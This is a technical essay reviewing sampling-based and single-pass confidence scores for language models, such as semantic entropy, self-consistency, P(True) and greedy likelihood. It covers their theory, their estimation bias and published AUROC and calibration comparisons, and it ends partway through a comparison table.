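# Sampling-Based Uncertainty in Language Models: More Compute or a Different Measurement?

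## The confidence signals and the question about them

Uncertainty estimation for language models means giving each answer a score that tracks how likely it is to be right. A language model is a program that continues text. Its wrong answers usually read as smoothly as its right ones, so readers get little help from the prose in deciding what to check. Stronger models still have this problem. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting guesses on 59% of the factual questions it cannot answer correctly.

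A confidence score can come from a single answer, using either the probabilities the model computed while generating it or a number the model outputs when prompted to rate its confidence. It can also come from sampling several answers to the same question and checking whether they agree. Agreement has often looked like the better guide to whether an answer is correct, but sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one. Whether the extra compute explains the advantage depends on what each score measures, which in turn depends on how a model produces text.

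### How one prompt gives different answers

A language model generates text one token at a time. Tokens are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the prompt and the text so far. A decoding rule then picks one token and adds it to the text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

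Randomness enters when each token is picked. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text each time. Sampling draws the token at random, and a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. At temperature 1 the draw uses the model's probabilities unchanged, and near 0 it is almost greedy. Many systems also exclude the least probable tokens. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled at temperature 1 but only from the 50 most probable tokens, which they narrowed further to the most probable tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

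Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey and test of 21 uncertainty methods, that the effect of random sampling depends on how probability is spread across the possible tokens. When one token has nearly all the probability, sampling almost always picks it. When several tokens are about equally probable, different runs can pick different ones, and because each chosen token becomes part of the context for the next, an early difference can affect the rest of the text. In a medical example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. If the model first writes a reasoning trace (the text it produces while working towards an answer), two runs can diverge at hundreds of additional points.

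Behind the individual answers lies what can be called the answer distribution: the probability the model gives to each distinct answer, summed over all wordings and all reasoning that lead to it. For a prompt x and an answer a,

P(a | x) = Σ P(s | x), summed over every complete text s that gives the answer a.

Nobody can compute this sum directly, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length. But each sample, meaning one complete random generation, is a draw from the answer distribution, so K samples give an estimate of that distribution, though a rough one when K is small. The temperature and the cut-offs also reshape the distribution, so strictly speaking it is a property of the model and its decoding settings together.

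### Scores from one generation

A single-pass signal is a confidence score that needs only one generation, or only a reading of the prompt. The oldest kind is logit confidence, which uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. ("Logits" are the raw numbers that the model converts into probabilities.) The probability of a whole text of n tokens is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, the sequence log-likelihood:

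log P(s | x) = log P(s₁ | x) + log P(s₂ | x, s₁) + … + log P(sₙ | x, s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

This number punishes length. Five tokens at probability 0.9 each give a product of 0.59, and twenty such tokens give 0.12, though the model was equally sure of every step. The usual repair is to divide by the number of tokens:

length-normalised log-likelihood = (1/n) × log P(s | x)

Both texts now get the same score, log 0.9. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) points out that this correction has worked in practice but has little theory behind it. In effect, it assumes that long answers are no more uncertain than short ones. On trivia questions, where the reference answer is typically short, a rambling answer may well be more likely to be wrong, so the correction can discard useful information.

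A deeper problem is that a model splits its probability among different wordings of the same claim. If it might write either "France's capital is Paris" or "Paris is France's capital", each sentence gets a lower probability than the claim they share. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, describe this as uncertainty over tokens where a user wants uncertainty over claims. Adding up the probabilities of all paraphrases would fix this, but no one can list every paraphrase of a complex claim.

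One way round is to make the answer itself the subject of a question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, show the model a question and a proposed answer, ask whether the proposed answer is true, and offer the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model puts on the first option:

P(True) = P("True" | question, proposed answer, the request to judge it)

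The model gives its judgement in a single token, so paraphrases no longer matter. But the judgement is a separate step, which can go wrong independently of the answer. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 50% without worked examples in the prompt, and that adding examples improved its calibration.

P(True) refers to procedures that need very different amounts of compute. In the basic form, the only one that takes a single pass, the model sees one answer and judges it. In a second form, Kadavath and colleagues first show the model five of its own samples as "brainstormed ideas" and then ask about one of them, which improved the judgements markedly on short-answer tasks. Farquhar and colleagues compared their method with a version of this second form, so the P(True) in their comparison required a full set of samples.

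Verbal confidence is the confidence a model states in words or numbers. A stated number is used directly, so "61%" becomes 0.61. Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it by further training OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic questions labelled with the model's actual success rate on each type of question. A year later, in *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) got usable numbers from chat models by prompting alone. They asked for a probability either together with the answer (one-stage prompts) or after it (two-stage prompts). They also let models choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and converted the phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people.

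Verbal confidence works with any model that returns text, including commercial ones that don't expose token probabilities, but it is much less clear what the number represents. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, cite earlier findings that a model may give answer A with 100% confidence in one run and answer B with 95% in the next, which is impossible under a single consistent set of beliefs about the question.

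### Scores from several generations

Self-consistency began as a way of choosing an answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write many reasoning traces for the same problem, threw the traces away and took a majority vote over the final answers. With 40 samples per problem, the vote raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a Google model, on school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The size of the majority then serves as a confidence score:

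self-consistency = (number of samples that give the most common answer) / K

Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the length-normalised probability of its text. That gave 74.1%, no better than an unweighted vote. The model assigned very similar probabilities to the different texts, so its logit confidence in a whole worked solution was barely useful for separating good solutions from bad ones, although the count of final answers was useful for this.

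Counting answers requires a rule for when two are the same. This is trivial for numbers. For sentences, Kuhn and colleagues proposed semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues later developed further. The first two of its three steps are to draw K samples and group them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each logically implies the other, given the question. "Paris" implies nothing on its own, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it implies "The capital of France is Paris." A smaller language model makes these comparisons, checking each new answer against only one member of each existing group. When Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand, its judgments matched the labels about 93% of the time on one dataset and 96% on another.

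The third step is to compute the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of how widely a distribution spreads:

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) × ln p(c | x), summed over the groups c

With natural logarithms, the entropy is measured in nats. An entropy of zero means that every sample has the same meaning. The full version calculates p(c | x) by adding up the probabilities of the sampled texts in each group and rescaling the totals so that they sum to one. The discrete version uses the share of samples in each group instead, so it needs no access to token probabilities. Farquhar and colleagues found that it performs about as well.

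Suppose someone asks a model in which city a certain engineer was born, and ten samples give London six times, Cambridge three times and Bristol once. Self-consistency is 6/10, or 0.6. The discrete semantic entropy is

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1) = 0.306 + 0.361 + 0.230 ≈ 0.90 nats.

For scale, ten samples with ten different meanings would give an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30 nats. If the six London answers came in three wordings, two samples each, and were grouped by exact string instead of by meaning, the entropy would be 1.56 nats and the model would look far less certain than it is. Grouping by meaning can also separate answers that belong together. Farquhar and colleagues report a case where the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate groups and so flagged an acceptable answer as doubtful.

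Of the two sampling scores, self-consistency depends only on the share of samples that give the leading answer, while entropy also depends on how the rest of the probability is spread across other answers. If the four samples that did not say London had all said Cambridge, self-consistency would still be 0.6, but the entropy would fall to 0.67 nats. If they had named four different cities, the entropy would be 1.23 nats.

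### Ranking answers and stating odds

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. It can rank right answers above wrong ones, and it can match the probability that an answer is right.

The standard measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In plain terms it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A coin toss gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. (For semantic entropy one flips the sign, since high entropy means low confidence.)

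Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. A score p is perfectly calibrated if

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p, for every value of p.

If self-consistency is calibrated, the leading answer is correct on 60% of the questions where it wins 60% of the samples. To measure the error, researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps. This average is called the expected calibration error.

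Good calibration doesn't guarantee a high AUROC, or the reverse. A model that is right on 60% of questions and attaches "60%" to every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every answer gets the same score. If a model instead states 99% on every right answer and 95% on every wrong one, its AUROC is 1. Anyone who knew to set the cut-off at 97% could catch every error, but a user who took the 95% at face value would be badly misled. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change it, which is why Kadavath and colleagues call it "indifferent to calibration."

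Bad calibration is often easier to fix than bad ranking. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained on human feedback gave probabilities that were far too extreme, and that a single temperature adjustment, the same one on three different tests, largely corrected them. Rescaling of that kind cannot fix a bad ranking. A change of method can also improve calibration much more than ranking. When Tian and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 on trivia questions, replacing the share of ten samples with a verbal probability from a single pass cut the calibration error from 0.140 to 0.068, but a measure of how well the score picks out answers to keep rose only from 0.869 to 0.879. Some authors also use the terms loosely. Podolak and Verma, for instance, describe their AUROC figures as "calibration quality", but AUROC measures ranking, so the figures don't show whether the stated percentages are accurate.

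Ranking matters most for a monitor that decides whether to pass on or hold back each answer. Semantic entropy is not a probability, so its calibration can't be measured until someone converts it into one.

### Three explanations for the advantage of sampling

Ou and colleagues ran 16 of their methods on small open models that answered without writing out any reasoning. Two scores that measure agreement among samples ranked best overall. The next best was the plain probability of the generated sequence, which is available for any answer without extra computation. Rankings like this don't account for the inference budget, which is what a method uses per question at run time, measured in generated tokens, operations, delay or money. Three hypotheses offer different explanations for the advantage of sampling.

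The first is that sampling does better only because it uses more compute. Podolak and Verma argue this most directly. They think semantic entropy seems superior because it uses more tokens, not because of the grouping or the entropy formula. In their experiments it used about fourteen times as many tokens as a bare answer with a stated confidence. If they are right, the advantage should almost disappear when both methods use the same amount of compute. A model that used as many tokens on one long reasoning trace as it would have used on ten short answers, and then stated its confidence, should get about the same AUROC. The choice of method would then be a matter of convenience.

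The second hypothesis is that sampling works better because it exposes the answer distribution. A single answer of "London" doesn't show that the model might also have answered "Cambridge", whereas ten samples include "Cambridge" three times. Podolak and Verma also hold a version of this view. They contrast it with the possibility that the model has an internal state that encodes its confidence and can simply report it. In the account they favour, which they call self-sampling, no such readable state exists, and the model can give a reliable number only after generating some of the alternatives.

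On this account, the content of the tokens matters more than their number. At equal budgets, a long trace that tries out rival answers should match sampling, while an equally long trace that only elaborates on London should do worse. This account also makes a prediction that the first hypothesis does not: if some method could read the answer distribution from the model's internal activations, one pass should do as well as ten samples with a small fraction of the compute.

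These two hypotheses are hard to distinguish by comparing methods at equal budgets alone. Longer reasoning uses more compute and also tends to bring up more alternatives, so equal performance at equal budgets is consistent with both. Distinguishing them requires an experiment that holds the number of tokens fixed and varies whether alternatives appear in them.

The third hypothesis is that sampling measures a different quantity. Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, separate uncertainty, U(x), from confidence, C(x, s). Uncertainty is a property of the prompt x and describes how widely the possible answers spread, while confidence applies to one particular answer s. In the birthplace example, the semantic entropy is 0.90 nats whichever answer the user receives, but London deserves more confidence than Bristol. Lin et al. argue that it is a mistake to use U(x) to predict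 whether a given answer is correct, as much earlier work did, and that confidence is more reliable for this. Usage still varies, and *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes the distinction but then treats the two terms as mostly interchangeable.

If spread and confidence are different quantities, which score does better at equal compute should depend on the question. Lin, Hilton and Evans included in their arithmetic tests requests such as naming any prime number below 208. There are 46 of them, so ten samples could give ten different correct answers and still have the highest entropy possible for ten samples. A judgement of whether the single answer "113" is correct doesn't depend on how many other answers are correct. The hypothesis also predicts that combining the two kinds of score should beat either kind alone at the same total compute. The total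 must be the same because averaging two noisy measurements of the same quantity also improves accuracy. Replacing one sample with a judgement therefore has to give better results than keeping the sample.

The third hypothesis needs one correction before anyone tests it, because confidence scores can also require many generations. Semantic entropy describes the prompt, while the share of samples that agree with a particular answer is a score for that answer, and both take ten samples to compute. An experiment that compares semantic entropy with verbal confidence therefore changes both the number of generations and whether the score describes the prompt or a particular answer.

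## What theory says one pass can and cannot reveal

A model's weights, its decoding settings and the prompt together fix the answer distribution, whether or not anyone samples from it. Sampling can reveal that distribution, just as rolling a loaded die reveals odds that its shape already fixed. A sampling run adds only a stream of random numbers to the weights and the prompt, and these carry no information about where an engineer was born. Ten samples therefore can't contain anything about the question that the model didn't already contain.

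An answer's probability is a sum over all the outputs that give that answer, and samples are useful because a single pass usually computes only some of the terms. A single pass computes the whole sum when the reply to a multiple-choice question is one letter, but almost none of it when the reply comes after pages of reasoning.

### One-token answers

Suppose a prompt offers four options and asks for a single letter, with no reasoning first. The probabilities the model gives to A, B, C and D as its first token are the answer distribution. If a little probability goes to variants such as a lower-case "b", it is easy to add that to the matching option. One pass therefore gives the exact distribution and its entropy, while sampling can only give noisy estimates of them.

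To see how noisy, count each sample as 1 if it gives answer a and as 0 if it doesn't. If a has probability p, this count has variance p(1 − p). Averaging K independent counts divides the variance by K, so the typical error in a sampled share is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / K)

| True probability p | K = 2 | K = 10 | K = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
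| 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Halving the sampling error takes four times as many samples. If an experiment found that ten samples beat the exact probabilities on one-letter questions, the result would probably be due to luck or a bug.

One pass also gives P(True) exactly, but this need not equal the probability of "London" as an answer to the original question. A model could put 0.6 on "London" and then, when asked whether that answer is correct, put 0.9 on "True".

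### Free text

In the engineer's birthplace example, the model's actual probabilities, which we now use instead of ten samples, might be "London" (0.25), "In London" (0.20), "It was London" (0.15), "Cambridge" (0.30) and "Bristol" (0.10). "Cambridge" is the most likely string, but London is the most likely meaning because its three phrasings add up to 0.60.

Greedy decoding would answer Cambridge here, because the five replies start with five different tokens and the Cambridge reply starts with the most probable one. If the three London replies had been "London", "London, England" and "London, in England", the first token "London" would have had probability 0.60 and greedy decoding would have answered London. The two versions differ only in the word order of the replies, and the model assigns each answer the same total probability in both.

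The entropy over the five strings is 1.54 nats, and over the three meanings it is 0.90. The difference has an exact interpretation:

entropy over strings = entropy over meanings + average entropy of the wording, given the meaning

Cambridge and Bristol have one wording each, so they add nothing to the last term. The entropy among London's three wordings is 1.08 nats. Multiplying this by London's weight of 0.60 gives the missing 0.65 nats.

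An example from Kuhn and colleagues shows that string probabilities alone don't determine how uncertain a model is about its answer. Asked for the capital of France, a model gives three replies with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The entropy over meanings is 0.94 nats if the replies are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", but 0.33 nats if the second is "It's Paris". A single pass that produced "Paris" would give a probability of 0.5 in both cases, although the probability of Paris as an answer is 0.5 in the first and 0.9 in the second. The pass does give a lower bound on the answer's probability, since an answer is at least as probable as any one of its wordings.

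### Answers after reasoning

When a model writes a reasoning trace r before its answer, the answer's probability is a sum over traces:

p(a | x) = Σ p(r | x) × p(a | x, r), summed over every trace r

A single pass follows one trace and gives p(a | x, r), which is only one of the values that must be averaged over traces to get p(a | x). Suppose there are two equally likely traces, one ending 99% sure of "yes" and the other 99% sure of "no". The true probability of "yes" is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5, but logit confidence in the final answer is 0.99 whichever trace the model takes. It would also be 0.99 on a question where every trace led to "yes", so the score would not distinguish the two questions, and both ranking and calibration would fail.

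A standard identity in probability theory shows how much of the uncertainty stays out of reach. Write q for p("yes" | x, r), which varies from trace to trace. Then

p(1 − p) = variance of q across traces + average of q(1 − q)

In the example, this is 0.25 = 0.2401 + 0.0099. About 96% of the variance comes from which trace the model takes, and the probabilities at the end of a trace describe only the other 4%. When the model answers in one token with no trace, the first term is zero and one pass gives the exact variance.

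Real models show the same pattern as the made-up numbers in the example. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), a study of models that take images as well as text, had a model reason and answer, then do both again with everything it had written still in view. On 200 visual mathematics problems, the log-probability of the answer rose from clearly below zero in the first round to close to zero in the second, which means the model appeared almost certain. Traces that mentioned the eventual answer more often also tended to end with a higher probability on it, even when it was wrong. The probability at the end of a trace mostly measures how well the answer fits the text just before it.

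One pass leaves some record of the alternatives, since every fork in the trace shows up as a token whose probability is well below 1. But the pass doesn't show where the other branch would have led, and most forks are harmless choices between phrases like "First" and "To begin". As a compromise, *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) proposes reducing the trace to at most ten tokens that bear on the answer, swapping in alternatives that had a probability above 0.01, one token at a time, and adding up the results. The sum covers traces close to the one the model wrote, but leaves out any very different approach to the problem, because that would change far more than one token.

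### How a few samples mislead

Sampling avoids the problem of wordings and traces because it draws them in proportion to their probability under the model. The resulting estimates contain error, some of it systematic.

The share of samples with the answer "London" equals, on average, the model's probability of giving that answer. Self-consistency is biased because it uses the share of whichever answer is most common in the samples. With the probabilities above, two samples agree 46% of the time (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.01). Self-consistency is 1 when they agree and 0.5 when they don't, so it averages 0.73, although the true probability of "London" is 0.60.

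Entropy errs in the flattering direction too. Two samples give an entropy of zero when they agree and ln 2, or 0.69, when they don't, for an average of 0.37 nats against a true 0.90. This happens with any number of samples. Chance makes the shares lopsided in one direction or another, and lopsided shares have lower entropy. *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (2022) contains a proof and the size of the effect to a first approximation. In the notation used here, with M possible meanings,

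average estimate − true entropy ≈ −(M − 1) / (2K)

For three meanings the shortfall is about 0.10 nats with ten samples and 0.025 with forty.

*Entropy inference and the James-Stein estimator* (2008) describes the oldest repair, the Miller–Madow correction, which adds this amount back using the number of meanings that appeared in the samples. With five samples, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) puts the correction at 0.1 nats when two answers appear and at most 0.4. But the correction is zero when all the samples agree, which is when it is most needed. A model that gives its most likely answer a probability of 0.9 will repeat that answer in all ten of ten samples about 35% of the time.

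McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) measured the shortfall on five open models of up to 12 billion parameters in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They approximated the true entropy using 100 samples and their token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy computed from ten samples was too low on average. Adding up likelihoods instead of counting answers didn't remove the bias, presumably because a meaning that never appears in the samples has no likelihood to add.

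Their correction comes from ecology, where a biologist who has caught ten animals may want to know how many species are still in the woods. Species that turned up exactly once are the clue. If k meanings appeared in K samples and f₁ of them appeared once, the estimated total is

M ≈ k × K / (K − f₁)

For six Londons, three Cambridges and one Bristol, the formula gives 3 × 10 / 9, or about 3.3 meanings. It fails when every sample is different, so McCabe and colleagues combine it with another estimate based on how strongly the answers imply one another. On biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers each, their version cut the mean squared error of the entropy estimate from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83, depending on the model.

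This bias may matter less for catching wrong answers than it seems. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the answers, and the bias mostly compresses the top of the scale, because the shortfall is largest where there are many meanings. In the same experiments, two estimates of the number of meanings flagged wrong answers better than most of the entropy scores, so even a rough measure of the spread seems to work fairly well.

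### The argument for one greedy answer

One way to avoid the difficulty of estimating entropy is to use the likelihood of a single greedy answer instead. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024) argue in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs* that this measure is just as principled.

Their argument starts from scoring rules, which are penalties for probability forecasts. A rule is "proper" if a forecaster can do no better, on average, than to state the true probabilities. Each proper rule yields a measure of uncertainty: the average penalty a distribution receives when the outcomes come from that same distribution. The logarithmic rule charges −ln p for an outcome of probability p, and its average is the entropy. The zero-one rule charges nothing if the outcome is the one the forecast ranked first and 1 otherwise. Its average is

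uncertainty = 1 − p(y* | x), where y* is the most probable text

This needs only one probability, that of y*. Nobody can search all texts for y*, but greedy decoding usually gets close. Aichberger and colleagues therefore use the negative log-likelihood of the greedy answer, without dividing by length, and call it G-NLL.

They also prove bounds on how many samples each quantity takes. To get within ε of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, when sampling from the model's own distribution, it is enough to draw

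- for the likeliest text: K ≥ ln(1/δ) / P, where P is the total probability of texts whose log-probability is within ε of the best
- for the entropy over strings: K ≥ (b − a)² × ln(2/δ) / (2ε²), where a and b are the lowest and highest log-probabilities of any text

With the five birthplace replies, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first bound is 10 samples and the second is 223. Both numbers are sufficient, but fewer samples might be enough. The gap should be larger for actual text because the range from a to b is enormous. In small simulated distributions, greedy decoding found the most likely sequence in nearly every setting, while entropy estimates stayed noisy even with many samples.

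The likelihood of the most likely text is therefore easier to estimate than the entropy, but it isn't necessarily better at predicting errors. Both rules are proper, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The likelihood also still depends on wording. In the birthplace example, the most likely text is "Cambridge", at 0.30, even though the most likely meaning is London, at 0.60. Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge this problem and define a counterpart over meanings, which is the probability of the most likely group. They note that estimating it takes several samples, so it saves no compute compared with semantic entropy. They leave open whether it can be approximated with less compute.

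That leaves the question to experiment. The experiments covered six open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on trivia, search-engine questions and elementary mathematics, asking for either a short phrase or a full sentence. G-NLL had an average AUROC of 0.721, compared with 0.707 for the best of five entropy scores, each with ten samples and a tuned temperature. G-NLL won 13 of the 18 comparisons. It did best on short phrases, where there is little room for rewording, while on full sentences it won three and lost three. Two of those three wins were large and came from models without instruction tuning, a result that does not follow from the argument about wordings alone.

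However, the experimenters marked the greedy answer right or wrong, and G-NLL scores that same answer. The five measures it was compared with were all entropies, which describe the prompt. The comparison left out the natural alternative, the share of samples that agree with the greedy answer. Some of G-NLL's lead may therefore come from scoring the answer that was graded, a point Lin, Trivedi and Sun had already made about confidence and uncertainty.

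A second test found the opposite. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian, 2025) used the log-likelihood of one near-greedy answer, generated at temperature 0.1, as a baseline for three instruction-tuned models on four datasets. Its AUROC ranged from 0.58 to 0.70. Discrete semantic entropy beat it in all twelve model-dataset combinations with five samples, and in eight with two samples. Whether one greedy likelihood is enough therefore depends heavily on the set-up, though it plausibly is for short factual phrases. Neither test covers answers that follow a long reasoning trace, where the likelihood of the whole text mostly reflects how the model happened to word its reasoning.

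### Using likelihoods to save samples

Counting samples and reading likelihoods each compensate for a weakness in the other, though they are usually presented as competing methods. Ciosek and colleagues combine them in a Bayesian estimate of semantic entropy that accounts for every answer distribution still plausible given the samples so far.

The estimate starts from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of expressing beliefs about a set of unknown probabilities. It has one parameter per meaning. All the parameters begin at the same small value α, and each sample adds 1 to the parameter of its meaning. The estimate is the average entropy over all the distributions that this belief allows, weighted by how plausible they are. With three possible meanings and α = 1, two samples with the answer London give an estimate of 0.78 nats, where simple counting gives zero. The estimate falls gradually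 with more agreement, as it should, reaching 0.47 nats when ten out of ten samples have the answer London.

In practice, nobody knows how many meanings a question allows. Ciosek and colleagues estimate how common each count is from 200 training questions per dataset, rule out counts smaller than the number of meanings already sampled, and average over the rest.

The estimate then also uses the likelihoods of the sampled strings. The probability of a meaning is at least the total probability of the different strings seen with that meaning, so the estimate can discard every distribution that violates this bound. If two samples are the same string, counting treats them identically whether the model gave that string a probability of 0.25 or 0.97. With the likelihoods, the two cases differ. At 0.25, the bound is weak and plenty of uncertainty remains. At 0.97, with three possible meanings, the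 entropy can't exceed 0.16 nats, and further samples would be nearly pointless.

The gain is largest when samples are scarce. With two samples, the Bayesian estimate had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, by about 0.07 on average. With five samples, the average gain was under 0.02. Over the whole range, Ciosek and colleagues report that their method needs 59% as many samples to reach the same AUROC. That figure includes the effect of drawing more samples for harder questions, which is possible because the method also measures the uncertainty in its estimate.

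The method works even with one sample. With nothing to count, the estimate depends only on that sample's likelihood, yet on the two Llama models it beat the near-greedy log-likelihood baseline. This is odd because Aichberger and colleagues found that a greedy answer's likelihood was a much better guide than a random sample's. The low baseline scores in Ciosek and colleagues' work may therefore partly reflect how they set up the baseline, and they are weaker evidence against single likelihoods than they first appear.

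The bound is of little use for answers that follow long reasoning. A 200-token trace with an average token probability of about 0.9 has a total probability below one in a billion. A lower bound that small excludes almost nothing, so the estimate relies on counting.

### Estimation error and model error

Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning*, split the error of a confidence score into two parts, and the split is useful well beyond their own method. Let c be 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't, let p be the answer's true probability under the model, and let p̂ be an estimate that is right on average. Then

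average of (p̂ − c)² = average of (p̂ − p)² + (p − c)²

The first term on the right is estimation error, which measures how far the estimate is from the model's probability. The second is model error, which measures how far the model's probability is from the truth. When the estimate is the share of K samples that give the answer, the estimation error is the variance given earlier, p(1 − p)/K.

For London, with p = 0.6, the estimation error is 0.12 with two samples, 0.024 with ten and 0.006 with forty. The model error is 0.16 if London is correct and 0.36 if it isn't, regardless of the number of samples. By the tenth sample, most of the error comes from the model rather than from sampling. In the extreme case, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has no estimation error and a model error of 1.

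A bigger sampling budget can reduce only estimation error. A different kind of score, such as a stated confidence, converges to a different value of p, so it has its own model error, which may be larger or smaller. If a gap between the two methods comes from model error, it should remain even when both have all the tokens they can use.

Zhou and colleagues apply the split to trace likelihoods, which they call perplexity. In theory, estimation error falls exponentially here, because the exact probability of any generated trace can be computed from the model. But the probability of a long trace is close to zero even when its answer is right, so the model error is large. On four sets of mathematics problems, with a 7-billion-parameter model, the average calibration error was 73% for trace likelihoods and 13% for self-consistency. The paper's analysis also shows that the exponential rate degrades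 when probabilities are very small.

The hybrid method adds up the probabilities of the distinct traces that reach each answer and discards the least probable traces. On one dataset, it needed 32 samples to match the best accuracy that self-consistency reached with 64, and on another it needed 48 instead of 128. Adding up probabilities without discarding any traces saved no samples on two of the four datasets, so a good part of the gain comes from discarding. The method's confidence estimates improved only modestly, with average calibration error falling from 13.4% to 12.4%.

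### Why agreement should track truth

None of this explains why London's probability of 0.60 should be related to where the engineer was born. The answer distribution describes what the model would write. Even if we knew it exactly, it could be useless as a guide to the facts.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation based on how models learn. It studies semantic calibration, in which the score being checked is the probability of the leading meaning. It focuses mainly on base models, which have learned only to predict the next token of existing text.

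A base model would be poorly calibrated in this sense if, on questions where its leading meaning has probability 0.7, that meaning were right only 60% of the time. If there are only two possible meanings, the other has probability 0.3, and the average training loss on these questions is −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3), or 0.696. Lowering the leading meaning's probability to 0.6 whenever it is 0.7 would reduce the loss to 0.673. This crude rule would improve the model without any new knowledge about particular questions. Training consists of finding such improvements, so a well-trained model shouldn't have any left.

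Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings if and only if raising or lowering the probability of the leading meaning, based on its current value, cannot reduce the model's loss. Applying this result to real models requires assuming that training leaves no easy improvement unused. They consider this assumption plausible but have proved only weaker versions of it.

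A model writes token by token, so to make an answer that means London less likely, it must adjust the first token before it has settled on a wording. This is easy only if the model has some internal estimate of how likely it is to end up at London. The theory therefore predicts calibration where a model can anticipate its own answer distribution from the question alone. It makes no prediction for models after reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers and no longer penalises misplaced probability in the same way. It also gives no reason to expect calibration when a model reasons first, since reasoning is meant to reach an answer the model couldn't have anticipated.

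The experiments fit these predictions well. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 samples per question at temperature 1, in more than 650 combinations of model, dataset and answer style, with models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. Comparing three versions of one Mistral model helped locate the cause. The base version and a version trained further on example conversations were reasonably calibrated, but a version that had also gone through preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers, was clearly miscalibrated.

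Reasoning broke the calibration of base models, unexpectedly making them underconfident on school mathematics problems. The most common answer was almost always right, but its share was only a weak majority. A monitor that treated the shares as probabilities of being correct would raise many false alarms. The shares could still rank answers usefully, because ranking does not require calibration, but the argument about training loss does not guarantee that either.

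Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition. For each of several Qwen models, they trained a small add-on to output the model's answer distribution from the question alone, before any answer or reasoning. Agreement among the model's samples was well calibrated where the add-on succeeded and less so where it struggled. So where theory gives the best reason to trust agreement, a single pass with light training can produce much the same distribution as sampling. When a model reasons first, the single pass tends to fail. Sampling is then hard to replace, but the theoretical reason to trust the share of samples giving each answer no longer holds.

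## Early comparisons and their unequal budgets

In most comparisons published between 2023 and 2025, sampling outperformed the alternatives, sometimes by a wide margin. In many of them, sampling used between five and forty times as many generations as the score it beat. In others, the baselines also sampled, including some whose names suggest a single pass. The models were also much weaker than current ones, so the patterns in these results matter more than the exact figures.

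### Semantic entropy and its baselines

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters. They used about 8,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, which the models answered from memory, and about 8,000 questions from CoQA, which come with a passage containing the answer. With the largest model and ten samples per question, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.828 on TriviaQA and 0.767 on CoQA.

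Plain sequence entropy, which treats every wording as a separate answer, reached 0.802 and 0.753. Kuhn and colleagues computed it from the same ten samples as semantic entropy, so the two measures had equal generation budgets. The gaps of 0.026 and 0.014 between them come from grouping answers by meaning. This is good evidence for the grouping step, but it can't show whether sampling beats a single pass, because both measures need the samples. Counting the distinct meanings among the ten samples reached 0.79 on TriviaQA.

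The gap was much wider when Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison on six instruction-tuned models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and five question sets. These are the averages over all 30 combinations:

| Score | AUROC | Spent per question, besides the answer itself |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 | ten samples, plus grouping |
| Plain sequence entropy | 0.691 | the same ten samples |
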